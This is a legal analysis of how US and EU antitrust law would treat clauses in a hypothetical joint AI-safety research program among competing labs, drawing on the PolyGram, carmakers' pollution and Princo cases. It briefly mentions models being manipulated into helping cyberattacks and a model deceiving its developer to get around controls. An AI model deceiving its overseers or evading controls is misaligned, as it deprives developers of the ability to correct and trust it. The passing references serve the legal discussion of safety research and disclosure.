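The Three Tenors sang at the soccer World Cups of 1990, 1994 and 1998. PolyGram sold the recording of the first concert and Warner sold the second. According to the *Opinion of the Commission* by FTC chairman Timothy Muris, the two companies competed hard. When Warner's album came out in 1994, PolyGram advertised and discounted its 1990 album, and sold almost a million recordings in six months, up from 377,000 in the same months of 1993.

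Warner at first planned to release the 1998 concert alone, but Pavarotti had an exclusive contract with a PolyGram label, and PolyGram proposed a joint project. The companies split an $18 million advance to the promoter and agreed to share all profits and losses equally. Their contract barred both from releasing another Three Tenors recording outside the venture for four years, but allowed each to keep selling its older album.

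The companies then worried that the older albums would take sales from the new one. In March 1998 their executives agreed to what they called a moratorium, under which neither company would discount or advertise its older album. The agreement nearly collapsed when Warner's overseas division announced a discount campaign and PolyGram threatened to cut its own price in return. In June the companies learned that the new concert would repeat much of the music from the first two, and they renewed the moratorium for August 1 to October 15.

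The companies' lawyers found out about the agreement in late July. Each company then sent the other a letter disowning it, while executives privately promised to keep it. The companies largely kept it, but the new album still lost millions of dollars.

### Why free riding was no defense

PolyGram argued that the moratorium prevented free riding. A shopper might see an advertisement for the new album, go to the store and buy the 1990 album instead because it was cheaper. If that happened often, the companies would have less reason to advertise the new album. They might also drop their plans for a greatest-hits album and a boxed set.

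Ginsburg conceded that this had "some force" at first glance, but concluded that what PolyGram called free riding was just competition from products outside the venture. Atlas's agents had used the van line's equipment and training, whereas the older albums would benefit only from the interest that the new album's advertising would create. Ginsburg asked why, on PolyGram's reasoning, the companies could not also agree to stop advertising and discounting all their other records.

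Ginsburg borrowed an example from the FTC. When General Motors advertises a new sport utility vehicle, rival carmakers gain some customers too, but they still could not lawfully agree to stop discounting their existing models in return for a share of General Motors' profits. The agreement would be unlawful even if General Motors built the new vehicle jointly with one of them. Ginsburg doubted that consumers benefit from a new product that can make money only if older products stop competing with it.

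Under questioning from the commissioners, PolyGram's own lawyer conceded that the same moratorium would have been illegal per se if Sony had released the new album and persuaded PolyGram and Warner to accept it. Shoppers would have faced the same prices and lack of advertising in both cases, and Muris could find no principled reason why the joint venture should make a difference.

Muris also wrote that successful ancillary-restraint defenses had always involved limits on the venture itself, not on products outside it. That is hard to reconcile with Taft's list in Addyston Pipe, which allowed a partner to promise not to compete with the firm at all. A possible answer is that Taft's partners were committing their whole effort to one business, while PolyGram and Warner had deliberately kept their older albums separate. Muris accepted that merging the rights to all three albums would have needed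 a different analysis, weighing the merger's efficiencies against the lost competition.

### The quick look, step by step

The court accepted the FTC's version of the quick look, which has three steps:

1. The FTC has to show that the restraint is obviously likely to harm consumers, judging by economics and experience. The court then presumes that it is unlawful.
2. The defendant has to offer a justification that is plausible and that antitrust law recognizes. It does not have to prove the justification yet.
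3. If the defendant does so, the FTC has to explain why harm is still very likely, or produce evidence of it. The defendant must then prove that the restraint is harmless or that its benefits outweigh the harm.

The first step was easy because a promise not to discount is a form of price fixing, and a ban on advertising makes low prices harder to find. The FTC's evidence included a 1972 study that found limits on advertising eyeglasses had raised their average price by $7.48. It made no difference that the moratorium covered only two albums for about ten weeks.

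PolyGram objected that the FTC should first have to prove actual harm to competition. Ginsburg disagreed. He thought the presumption could arise from a "close family resemblance" between the restraint and a practice that courts had already condemned.

PolyGram lost at the second step because its only justification was that the new album would do better with less competition. The court therefore never had to consider the companies' market share, which had been so important in Rothery. A group of small labs might also lose before a court considered their market share if they made an equally suspect promise and had no better justification for it.

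The FTC had also examined the facts in case a court disagreed with it about the law. It found that the companies had committed to the new album months before they discussed a moratorium. PolyGram also did not change its advertising budget for the new album when the moratorium seemed likely to fail. A Warner executive testified that the companies didn't want shoppers to compare the albums and decide that the 1994 concert was "just fine for a few dollars less." Ginsburg did not review the FTC's findings of competitive harm because he had no need to.

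### General Leaseways and the organic connection

*General Leaseways, Inc. v. National Truck Leasing Association* (1984), an earlier case about truck leasing, shows the same problem in a venture that did more than sell an album. Judge Richard Posner considered an association of about 130 local companies that repaired one another's trucks. This let a small company promise its customers repairs anywhere in the country and compete with national chains such as Hertz.

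The association also spaced its members' locations, usually 10 or 20 miles apart, in a business where customers leased from a company within 25 miles. A member could open an outlet elsewhere under a different name, but trucks leased there would not get the repair service. The association also forbade members to join another full-service leasing network. General Leaseways broke both rules and sued to avoid expulsion.

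The association said it was preventing free riding, because a member that grew too large might demand more repairs than it supplied. Posner called this "terribly speculative." Members already charged each other for repairs, and the association had no evidence that helping another member had ever made anyone lose a better-paid job. This distinguishes the case from Rothery, where the agents paid almost nothing for the services they used in their own business.

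Posner found no "organic connection between the restraint and the cooperative needs of the enterprise." The companies could repair one another's trucks and still compete for customers, just as airlines compete while feeding passengers to one another. After a quick look, he concluded that the division of territories was illegal per se and that the association would probably have lost under the rule of reason too. But he was only upholding a temporary order that kept General Leaseways in the association, and he warned that a full trial might lead to a different conclusion.

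Ginsburg did not call PolyGram's moratorium illegal per se, but the two decisions support the same rule. A restraint on what a venture's members sell outside it is not lawful just because the venture is. The members have to show that the restraint helps the venture operate, and shielding the venture from competition does not count. The FTC allowed General Motors and Toyota to set up a joint car factory in 1984, and Muris noted that nothing in that project restricted competition between the companies' existing models.

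The rule can allow some restraints on outside products. The FTC's *Final Order* against PolyGram banned agreements with competitors to limit truthful advertising, but made an exception for written agreements that passed the two-part test for restraints in a lawful joint venture. The exception covered any recording, including those PolyGram made on its own. PolyGram would have had to prove that the exception applied.

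### Clause F as a ban on truthful comparisons

Like the older albums, the labs' models are products outside the venture. Suppose one lab's model refuses 98% of requests for dangerous information in a public test, and another member's model refuses 90%. A bank choosing between them might want to know this, but clause F would stop the first lab from advertising it. The lab would then gain less from making its model safer, even though the program is meant to improve safety. As Muris pointed out, limits on truthful advertising weaken companies' incentive to compete on whatever they can't advertise.

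The FTC has opposed such limits for decades. Its *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* (1979) said that industry self-regulation should not restrain truthful comparisons. The closest parallel to clause F is *Personal Protective Armor Association, Inc.* (1994), an FTC settlement that barred a trade association of bullet-proof vest makers from agreeing with its members to restrict comparative advertising. Vest buyers care about safety above all, as do some buyers of AI models. Because it is a settlement and not a court ruling, it shows only what the FTC was willing to challenge, not what a judge would decide.

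The labs could try to avoid the presumption of harm by citing California Dental, the 1999 case about a dentists' association that restricted its members' advertising. The Supreme Court called for a closer look at those restrictions because patients have trouble checking dentists' claims, and the rules were at least meant to prevent misleading ones. The FTC eventually lost that case. Claims about AI safety are also hard to check, since a model's 98% score may depend on which requests the testers chose. Clause F is also milder than the Three Tenors moratorium, because it doesn't affect prices and each lab can still advertise its own safety record.

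This might persuade a court to look more closely, but it wouldn't justify Clause F, which bans accurate comparisons along with misleading ones. If the labs are worried about deception, they could agree that any member making a comparison must publish its test method.

Two other defenses look weak. The labs might say that public attacks on each other's safety records would damage trust in AI generally. PolyGram similarly claimed that discounts and advertising could devalue the Three Tenors "brand," but the FTC found no evidence that they would. The labs might also say that customers would misunderstand the comparisons and choose badly. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the Indiana dentists who withheld x-rays from insurers.

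### Confidential results and a narrower clause

The best argument for clause F is that members might misuse confidential joint results. Suppose a lab lets the program test an unreleased model, and the researchers find that it gives dangerous instructions in 12 of 1,000 attempts. The lab starts fixing the problem. If another member can put that number in an advertisement, the lab has a good reason not to share its next model, and the program will have less to study.

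This argument has the connection Posner was looking for, because the program needs candor and the restraint protects it. Posner also thought that sellers find it hard to charge directly for information, unlike repairs, and test results are information. PolyGram had raised a similar point, that the moratorium protected confidential marketing plans, but did not develop it or offer evidence. Muris accepted in a footnote that a venture might sometimes justify limits on members' existing products, for example to stop one participant from misappropriating what another had contributed.

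But the argument covers only information a member gets through the program. Any lab can pay for access to a rival's released model, test it and publish the results. It can also quote a university's study or the rival's own safety report. None of this reveals anything shared in confidence, yet clause F would bar a lab from using any of it in a comparative advertisement.

A harder case is a ban on advertising joint results that the program has already published. A lab might hesitate to submit a model if it expects competitors to advertise the published score. But journalists and labs outside the program can use published results anyway, so a ban that binds only members would give the lab very little protection. If publicity discourages participation, the program could publish some findings without naming the model.

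A narrower clause F might read:

> Members may not use unpublished joint results, or confidential material from another member, to make or prepare an advertisement. They may still make truthful comparisons based on public information, or on tests they designed and ran without those results or that material. The restriction on any result ends once the program or the model's developer publishes it.

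The words "or prepare" cover a less obvious kind of misuse. Suppose a researcher learns from the joint tests that a rival's model is easier to fool in Portuguese. Her lab then runs a supposedly independent test in Portuguese and advertises the result. The lab knew to test in Portuguese only because of the program's findings, even though the advertisement doesn't quote them.

Such misuse would be hard to prove, especially after the seconded researchers return to their labs. The labs could reduce the risk by having people with no access to the joint results run any tests meant for advertising. Banning all comparisons for the life of the program would not be a safe solution, because it would restore the original clause.

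Clause C already limits shared model access and materials to safety work, which excludes advertising, so a plaintiff might say that even the narrower clause F is unnecessary. But clause C doesn't clearly cover the results of joint tests. The members could add results to clause C and drop clause F, or keep the narrower clause F to make clear that results are covered. Either choice would make the original clause F harder to defend, because it would show that the labs can protect confidential results without giving up truthful comparisons.

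## Publication embargoes: the carmakers' pollution research case, 1969

Clause B of the example program forbids members to publish joint findings for 90 days. American carmakers had a stricter rule when they pooled their research on exhaust pollution in the 1950s. No company could release data about a pollution control, or announce that it would use one, unless the others agreed. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association under Section 1, alleging that they had used the pool to delay pollution controls and to restrict publicity about their research. The case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, was settled, so no court decided whether the publication rule was illegal, but it is still a useful warning for labs that want to control when safety research becomes public.

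### How the research pool worked

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist in California, discovered that sunlight turns car exhaust into smog. The carmakers agreed in 1953 to study the problem together, according to Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*. In 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each company use the others' patents on pollution controls, and promised to exchange technical data. They had a legitimate reason to cooperate. Drivers gain little personally from cleaner exhaust, so a company that paid for the research alone might never have recovered the cost.

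A committee of the trade association managed the exchange. Judge Manuel Real (1973) recounted in a later case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, that the companies agreed through this committee to withhold development data and finished devices from the public unless all of them consented.

These rules gave a company little reason to be first, because its rivals could use whatever it invented and it needed their permission to tell customers about it. S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control for Los Angeles County, complained in 1964 that the arrangement seemed to guarantee that "no manufacturer would break ranks." The carmakers said they were cooperating to make faster progress.

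The Pacific Tribune, a communist newspaper in Vancouver, later printed much of the government's complaint in *Timetable for Disaster* (1972). The complaint described two delays in detail:

- In 1961 the carmakers allegedly agreed not to install positive crankcase ventilation outside California until the 1963 models. This device stops gases from leaking out of the engine, and Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* put its cost to the customer at $5 to $10. The government said that the companies could have installed it nationwide a year earlier, and that some had been willing to.
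- In early 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that exhaust controls would be technologically impossible before the 1967 models, although all of them could have managed 1966. They accepted the earlier date only after companies outside the car industry had developed competing devices.

The alleged limits on publicity would have made such delays easier to sustain, because California officials would have been unlikely to believe that exhaust controls were impossible if one carmaker had just announced working ones.

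### What the decree forbade

The government had first put the evidence before a grand jury, which sat for 18 months and returned no indictment. The government then brought the civil case and settled it after eight months of negotiation. In October 1969, Judge Jesse Curtis approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969) as a consent decree, which a court can enforce like any other order. The decree's full text is in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970).

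The decree barred the carmakers from conspiring to limit the development or sale of pollution controls. It also barred specific agreements with one another, or with other makers of vehicles or controls:

- to delay installing controls, or restrain a company's own decision about when to install them
- to restrict publicity about research and development on controls
- to exchange confidential information about controls
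- to cross-license future patents on controls
- to assess outside inventors' patents jointly, or to buy rights only if the other companies could have them on equally good terms
- to file joint statements with regulators about whether or when they could meet a standard, unless the regulator had authorized it in writing
- not to file individual statements with regulators

The carmakers also had to license their existing pooled patents to anyone who asked, without royalties.

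The decree still allowed the companies to share basic research on emissions, methods of testing controls, and results from testing advanced prototypes. Similar rules would permit much of the example program's work, since a shared test for deceptive behavior is a testing method and an unreleased model is much like a prototype. But these exceptions covered only the exchange of information. The ban on restricting publicity had no matching exception, although the Justice Department could approve an individual agreement in writing.

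### Why the settlement is weak authority

The carmakers settled without admitting liability. States, cities and private plaintiffs wanted Curtis to insist on an admission, which would have helped them win damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. By law, plaintiffs can use a judgment that the government wins at trial as evidence in their own suits, but they cannot use a consent decree this way. A decree can also forbid conduct that would otherwise be legal, because it is meant to prevent an alleged violation from recurring. The ban on publicity agreements therefore shows what the government wanted to stop and what the carmakers were willing to give up, but not that every research embargo is unlawful.

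Many states and cities sued anyway, but they did not get a ruling on the conspiracy either. In 1973, Judge Real assumed that the carmakers had made some agreement to delay installing pollution controls. He still dismissed the claims before him because the plaintiffs mainly wanted the companies to fit controls to cars already on the road. In his view, antitrust remedies existed to restore competition, and the plaintiffs were asking him to abate a nuisance.

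Real also wrote that the cross-licensing agreement was not illegal in itself, in the same footnote where he described the agreement to withhold data. Labs could cite this to show that a research pool can be lawful even if its members have added a questionable embargo. It would support little else, because Real did not analyze the embargo.

The decree's later history is more helpful to the labs. The Justice Department and the carmakers tried to relax it in 1981, but Curtis (1981) set their agreement aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* because they had not followed the required public procedure. In the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), he approved a looser version, set to last five years. The carmakers still could not agree to delay controls or not to file individual statements with regulators. But they could now agree to restrict publicity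 about their research if they sent the Antitrust Division a copy. The Division could still sue them later, even if it did nothing when it received the copy.

This was also a settlement, but the change makes sense if embargoes are sometimes a useful part of joint research and agreements to hold back the safer product rarely are.

### Four reasons to delay publication

Labs might want an embargo for several reasons, and the ancillary restraints doctrine supports some much better than others.

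One reason for a delay is to protect a patent or a member's secrets. In most countries, inventors who publish before they apply for a patent can lose the right to one, though US law generally gives them a year after publication to apply. A delay long enough to file the application protects the value of the joint work and would pass Taft's test. A fixed delay is a poor way to protect secrets, however, because they still come out after 90 days. If a report reveals how a member trained its unreleased model, the members should remove that passage and publish the rest.

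Another reason to delay publication is to check the results. Suppose a joint test finds that one lab's model deceived users in 40 of 500 trials, but a recheck shows that 35 of those 40 came from a scoring error. Publishing the first figure would have hurt the lab and the program's reputation. The doctrine supports a short delay here because the program exists to produce accurate findings. But the lab whose model did badly should not be able to prolong the checking until people lose interest in the results.

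The best reason for safety researchers to delay publication is to allow time to fix a vulnerability before attackers learn about it. If a report explains how to get a model to help with a cyberattack, anyone can use the method until the developer blocks it. The delay also encourages labs to submit unreleased models, as the narrower clause F would, and helps members sell safer products. A court can count both as benefits to competition.

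Such a delay also keeps customers from knowing about the flaw when they choose between models, and a plaintiff could compare the labs to the Indiana dentists who withheld x-rays. The labs could reply that the dentists were not using the time to repair anything, but that defense works only until the labs finish the repair.

The remaining reason for an embargo is to stop any member from gaining credit or customers by publishing first. The doctrine does not support this, because the embargo would protect the members from competition with one another. PolyGram's argument for the Three Tenors moratorium failed for much the same reason. Members can fairly complain if one lab presents the joint findings as its own work, but they can require it to credit the others.

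An embargo may serve more than one of these purposes, and a plaintiff would look at how the members used it. If they repaired a flaw in three weeks but didn't disclose it until one of them had launched a new product, they would have trouble persuading a judge that they were worried about attackers.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

The labs could copy coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a well-established practice in software security. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that can fix it, and gives the company a limited time before publishing. Google's Project Zero, which looks for serious software flaws, made 90 days the best-known limit. Under its 2021 policy, it publishes the details after 90 days if the company has not fixed the flaw. If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install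 it. The company gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organization that helps researchers and companies handle such reports, has traditionally published after 45 days, whether or not there is a fix.

This is the best model for a lawful embargo because its purpose limits its scope and length. It covers a particular flaw for about as long as a repair should take, and the company that made the mistake can't veto publication. The deadline also encourages a faster repair. The carmakers' rule had no deadline, and any carmaker could block an announcement.

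Competitors sometimes have to keep an embargo together. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors in most of the world's computers. If one company had explained its fix early, it could have exposed the others' customers. The companies planned to announce the flaws together on January 9, 2018, but press reports forced them to do so on January 3. They had kept the secret for seven months, much longer than the usual 90 days, because so many chip, software and cloud companies had to prepare fixes.

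No court appears to have decided whether this kind of embargo is an ancillary restraint. Its long use shows that it is practical and that security experts accept it, which would help the labs argue that their own embargo was reasonably necessary, though they could still lose.

The practice also needs some adjustment for AI. A software company can often remove a flaw completely, while a lab may only be able to make its model refuse a dangerous request more often. The four labs would need to decide in advance what counts as a fix. They might require an attack to fail in 99 of 100 attempts, and keep the deadline in case nobody can meet that standard.

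### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about a much larger security problem. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." Both are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

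The statement does not mention any agreement between the two companies to withhold their methods. Each could have decided this on its own after talking to the government, and Section 1 does not cover independent decisions. The joint statement doesn't prove that they agreed on anything beyond its contents.

If two labs made such an agreement, the government's involvement would not automatically make it legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by claiming that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. But if officials had advised the labs to keep an attack secret, that would be good evidence that the labs were trying to protect the public.

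The findings also show why 90 days is too short for some flaws. No single company can fix a weakness in mathematics that everyone uses. Governments, banks and software companies have to move to different cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods after 90 days could help attackers long before most defenders were ready.

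Anthropic treated two less dangerous findings differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production. A plaintiff could use this contrast to argue that labs can sort their findings by risk and don't need to delay them all.

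An embargo can keep the details of an attack secret while still allowing warnings about the danger. US agencies disclosed on December 2 that AI companies had found problems with cryptography now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption at once. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. An embargo could reduce such confusion by letting members say which products a flaw affects and what customers should do.

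### Clause B under the two-part test

Clause B should pass the first part of the test, because it covers only findings the members produce with pooled money and researchers. The labs could argue, citing *Dagher*, that the timing of the program's reports is a core decision. That argument is plausible for reports the program itself issues, but clause B restricts what four competing companies may publish, so the labs would be wise to defend it as ancillary.

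The second part, whether the clause is reasonably necessary, is harder. Ninety days is a familiar period in computer security, and after that any member can publish without asking the others. But the clause delays even findings that pose no security risk, and it would keep a flaw secret for weeks after the developer had fixed it. The members could avoid both problems by tying the delay to a fix. They could also make clause B much worse by copying the carmakers:

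| Version | Findings covered | When a member may publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause B as drafted | All joint findings | After 90 days | Delays harmless findings and flaws already fixed |
| Tied to a fix | Joint findings that would help attackers | After the fix, or after 90 days at the latest | Members may disagree about what counts as a fix |
| Open-ended | Joint findings and members' own findings | When every member consents | One lab can silence its competitors indefinitely |

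Suppose the program finds a flaw in one lab's model on March 1, and the lab fixes it by March 21. If the embargo is tied to the fix, any member can publish on March 21. Under clause B as drafted, they all have to wait until May 30. Under the open-ended version, a lab that plans to launch a product in June could withhold consent until the summer, or forever, without giving a reason.

The open-ended version is even harder to defend where it covers members' own findings. If one lab, using only its own staff and money, found a way to make its model much more resistant to manipulation, it would need permission from three competitors to tell customers. That is very close to what the carmakers allegedly did, and it restricts products outside the venture, as the Three Tenors moratorium did. A court might well apply only quick-look review. The labs could reply that a member's own research may draw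 on what it learned in the program, but limits on using shared material would address that more narrowly.

Even an embargo tied to a fix needs a way to handle exceptions, such as a flaw that takes a year to repair. The members could let an independent security expert extend the deadline to a new fixed date for a stated reason. If the labs voted on extensions themselves, they would be deciding when bad news about themselves or their competitors came out.

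The embargo should also let every member install a safeguard as soon as it is ready and tell customers it has done so. The carmakers' rule was so useful for delay because it covered the use of new controls as well as the research behind them. A lab can usually announce that it has fixed a problem without explaining how to exploit it.

A court applying the rule of reason could still strike down clause B. The four labs may produce much of the world's research on frontier models, so the court could treat even a short delay as serious. But a delay that ends when the repair is complete would be much easier to justify than one that lasts until competitors are ready to allow publication.

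### Reports to authorities

An embargo cannot override a legal duty to report an incident. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a general limit of 72 hours. A lab that waited for a 90-day embargo to end would miss all these deadlines.

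California exempts these incident reports from its public records law, so a lab can inform the state without revealing the details to attackers.

Most joint findings would not trigger such a duty. California's definition includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it. If the same model did this during ordinary work and made a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer might have to report it, even if the labs called the discovery a "joint finding".

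The labs also have an antitrust reason to keep their reports separate. Suppose a regulator asks whether developers could meet a new safety standard within a year, and only one of the four labs knows how. If the labs have agreed to answer together or not at all, the regulator may never find out. Competitors are generally free to lobby the government jointly, and the 1982 decree let the carmakers file joint statements again, but the decree still barred them from agreeing not to file individual ones.

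Clause B should therefore state that it does not apply to reports to public authorities, including voluntary reports. It should not require a lab to get the other members' approval or warn them before reporting, since either requirement would give them a chance to object. The exception should cover the 60 researchers as well as their employers. California bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who assess or manage critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. A researcher on loan to the program may be the first person to see such a danger.

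## Use limits and exclusivity: Princo, 2010

Clause C of the example program lets members use shared model access and materials only for safety work, and clause D forbids separate research in the same field. The strongest support for such clauses is the Federal Circuit's decision in *Princo Corporation v. ITC* (2010), about two companies that had developed recordable compact discs together. The court, which hears most US patent appeals, wrote that partners in a research venture can usually agree not to compete with the venture. But it was deciding whether a company could enforce its patents, not whether anyone had violated Section 1, and two of the ten judges thought the partners' alleged agreement was a classic antitrust violation.

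### Two ways to mark a position on a disc

Philips and Sony worked together in the 1980s and 1990s on discs that people could record at home. A blank disc needs position markings so that the recorder can track where its laser is on the disc. Philips proposed an analog method, which varied the frequency of the disc's groove, and Sony proposed a digital code. Engineers from both companies preferred the Philips method because it was simple and worked well. They included it in the Orange Book, the technical standard that all such discs came to follow.

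Philips licensed the necessary patents to disc makers as a package, on behalf of itself, Sony and several other companies. The package included Sony's patent on the digital method, because part of that patent might also have covered the standard. But disc makers could use the patents only for Orange Book discs, and Sony had allegedly agreed not to license the digital method for any other kind. In a 1993 letter, Philips and Sony had confirmed that they would license their patents outside the standard only in "exceptional" cases. The court did not decide whether this amounted to the alleged agreement, but assumed that the agreement existed and considered the legal consequences.

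Princo, a disc maker, took a license from Philips in the late 1990s and soon stopped paying. Philips asked the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports, to keep Princo's discs out of the country. Princo's defense was patent misuse, a doctrine under which courts won't enforce a patent while its owner is using it to gain power that the patent doesn't confer. In a leading case from 1942, a company leased its patented salt-dispensing machines only to canners who also bought its unpatented salt.

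In 2009 a three-judge panel partly agreed with Princo. It saw no benefit in an agreement between patent holders to give up separate licensing of competing technologies. The full court then reheard the case and ruled for Philips.

### Why the majority found no patent misuse

Judge William Bryson wrote that misuse requires a company to exploit the patent it is enforcing. The salt company had done this by requiring customers who used its patented machine to use its salt too. Philips was enforcing its patents on the analog method, but the alleged agreement restricted the use of Sony's digital patent, which nobody was trying to enforce.

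To show that these were separate matters, Bryson imagined that an unrelated company had owned the digital method and that Philips had persuaded it to keep the method off the market. That agreement would have harmed disc makers just as much and might have violated antitrust law, but it would not have been a misuse of Philips's own patents.

This part of the ruling is little help to the labs, because it leaves open whether the agreement was legal.

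### What the court said about research ventures

Bryson also ruled against Princo because it had not shown any harm to competition, and eight of the ten judges joined that part of his opinion. Courts judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and he thought they should judge a partner's promise not to compete with the venture in the same way. Such a promise assures each partner that the other won't exploit its investment. He cited the leading antitrust treatise, which treats as ancillary any agreement not to innovate in the same area outside a joint research project. Clause D is an agreement of this kind.

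Bryson considered the promise ancillary, so he refused to presume that it was harmful. Princo had to prove a "reasonable probability" that the digital method would have become a serious competitor, and it couldn't. The trade commission had found the method prone to error and its commercial prospects doubtful, and Princo had no evidence that any disc maker had asked for a license to make a different kind of disc.

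Suppose two labs in the example program propose different ways to detect deception in a model. The program adopts one as its standard test, and the lab that proposed the other promises not to offer its own method to anyone. Under *Princo*, a plaintiff would need evidence that the rejected method could have competed. Such evidence might be easier to find than it was for discs, since the plaintiff's experts could run both methods on the same models and compare the results.

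### The dissent

Judge Timothy Dyk, joined by one other judge, agreed that the rule of reason applied but would have used a quick look. Citing PolyGram, he called an agreement between competitors to suppress a technology "inherently suspect." Philips would then have had to justify the agreement, and its lawyer had conceded to the panel that he could think of no competitive justification. Dyk also noted that the companies had rejected the digital method for their standard in 1987, years before the 1993 letter. That makes it hard to believe they needed the promise to do the research.

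The two judges disagreed about whether Sony's promise not to license the method to others mattered. Dyk thought Sony could perhaps agree not to compete itself, but that keeping the technology from everyone else was much worse. Bryson called the distinction "illusory" because Sony would profit at the venture's expense whether it competed itself or licensed the method to others.

The judges also disagreed about the value of an unproven technology. Dyk noted that experts had once dismissed the light bulb and the telephone, and that even an inferior technology can provide some competition. Philips was charging royalties of half to two-thirds of a disc's selling price, so disc makers might have welcomed a cheaper method even if it was a little worse. The FTC filed a brief supporting neither side but agreed with Dyk that Princo did not have to prove the suppressed technology would have succeeded.

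Dyk's argument is especially strong for early research. If competing labs agree to abandon an idea before anyone has tested it properly, the agreement prevents the experiments that could show whether the idea would have worked. Under Bryson's standard, the labs would benefit from that lack of evidence.

Bryson and Dyk also disagreed about who had developed the digital method. Bryson treated it as a product of the collaboration. Dyk thought the record showed that Sony had developed it separately and kept working on it after the venture rejected it. Partners have a much better claim to control what they created together than what one of them created alone, so labs would be wise to record where each important idea came from.

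### The limits of Princo as authority

A Section 1 plaintiff would not have Princo's main problem, because it would not have to connect the agreement to a patent that someone was enforcing. The majority was also openly reluctant to extend misuse, a harsh doctrine that would have made Philips's patents unenforceable and rewarded a company that had stopped paying. A judge might be less reluctant to grant what a Section 1 plaintiff would seek, such as damages for customers or an order against the agreement.

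Most lawsuits against AI labs would also go to other federal appeals courts, which don't have to follow the Federal Circuit on Section 1. Those courts might still find Bryson's discussion of research ventures persuasive. But he was discussing an agreement he had only assumed to exist, and he relied heavily on the finding that the technology didn't work well.

The comparison is weaker still because Princo involved patents. Judge Sharon Prost, who joined Bryson's discussion of competitive harm but not his narrow view of misuse, noted that Sony could have given Philips an exclusive license to the digital method, which Philips could then have left unused. At first glance, she saw little difference between that and the alleged agreement. Dyk answered that Philips had not simply made that choice on its own. Prost's argument would help the labs even less, because no lab owns the right to study AI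 safety and none could license that right to the others.

### Borrowed material, joint results and independent research

Clauses C and D both restrict research, but the ancillary restraints doctrine supports limits on borrowed material much more strongly than limits on a member's own work.

A limit on what a member may do with the other members' material is the easiest restraint to defend. Like the buyer's promise on Taft's list, it only stops the member from using something against the company that supplied it. Similarly, as the Federal Circuit noted, the Supreme Court held in 1938 that patent owners could license an invention for some uses and not others. A lab that could refuse to share its unreleased model should usually be able to share it for safety testing only. The other labs can still compete using their own resources, as Atlas's agents could through separate companies.

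Limits on how members use joint results are harder to defend because every member helped pay for those results. Suppose each lab contributes $10 million toward a new way of finding hidden flaws in models. A lab that uses the method to build a better product is using something it helped pay for, and the others can do the same. The members could reasonably agree that nobody may patent the method and charge the others for it. But a promise not to use it to improve their products would limit competition without protecting anyone's secrets.

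A ban on independent research is the hardest restriction to defend because it applies even when a member uses only its own people, money and ideas. It removes competition that existed before the program, so the members need to explain convincingly why the program can't work without the ban.

### What the research statute excludes

Congress drew a similar line in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, which guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying research ventures and can spare them triple damages. The act does not protect an agreement "to restrict or require participation" by a member "in other research and development activities" unless the restriction is "reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of proprietary information" that a member has contributed, or of the venture's results.

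Clause D would have trouble qualifying for that exception. The labs' main argument for the clause is that a member might otherwise save its best ideas for its own research. That may be free riding, but it isn't misappropriation, because the member has taken nothing from the other labs. The exception would fit better if a lab were likely to use a rival's secrets in its separate research, but the members would still have to explain why a rule against using those secrets wasn't enough.

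Clause C fits the act better. The act's definition of a joint venture includes running the venture "on a protected and proprietary basis," so ordinary confidentiality rules should qualify. But the act also excludes agreements that restrict how members produce or market their other products, with no exception for misappropriation. If clause C stopped a lab from selling a model because its training had involved a shared technique, a plaintiff could argue that the clause restricted the product, and the labs would reply that it restricted only the use of shared information.

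Losing the act's protection doesn't make a clause illegal. The labs could still argue that it was ancillary, but they would face triple damages if they lost. When the act applies, the court has to consider competition in research as well as in products, and it can take worldwide research capacity into account. Including worldwide capacity would help the labs if many universities and foreign companies could do the same work, but it would help less if the work required access to a frontier model.

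### The European test and the research exemption

Labs that do business in Europe would also have to consider Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its third allows exemptions for those with sufficient benefits.

EU courts have their own ancillary restraints doctrine, with a stricter test of necessity. In *MasterCard v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice required that the main activity be impossible without the restriction, not just more difficult or less profitable. A restriction that passes this "objective necessity" test falls outside the prohibition, while an ancillary restraint in the United States still has to survive the rule of reason. A restriction that fails the test can still qualify for an exemption.

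Clause C has a reasonable chance of passing if no lab would open an unreleased model to its rivals without a use limit. Clause D probably fails. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models in 2025 while continuing their own safety research, which suggests that exclusivity isn't essential to such work.

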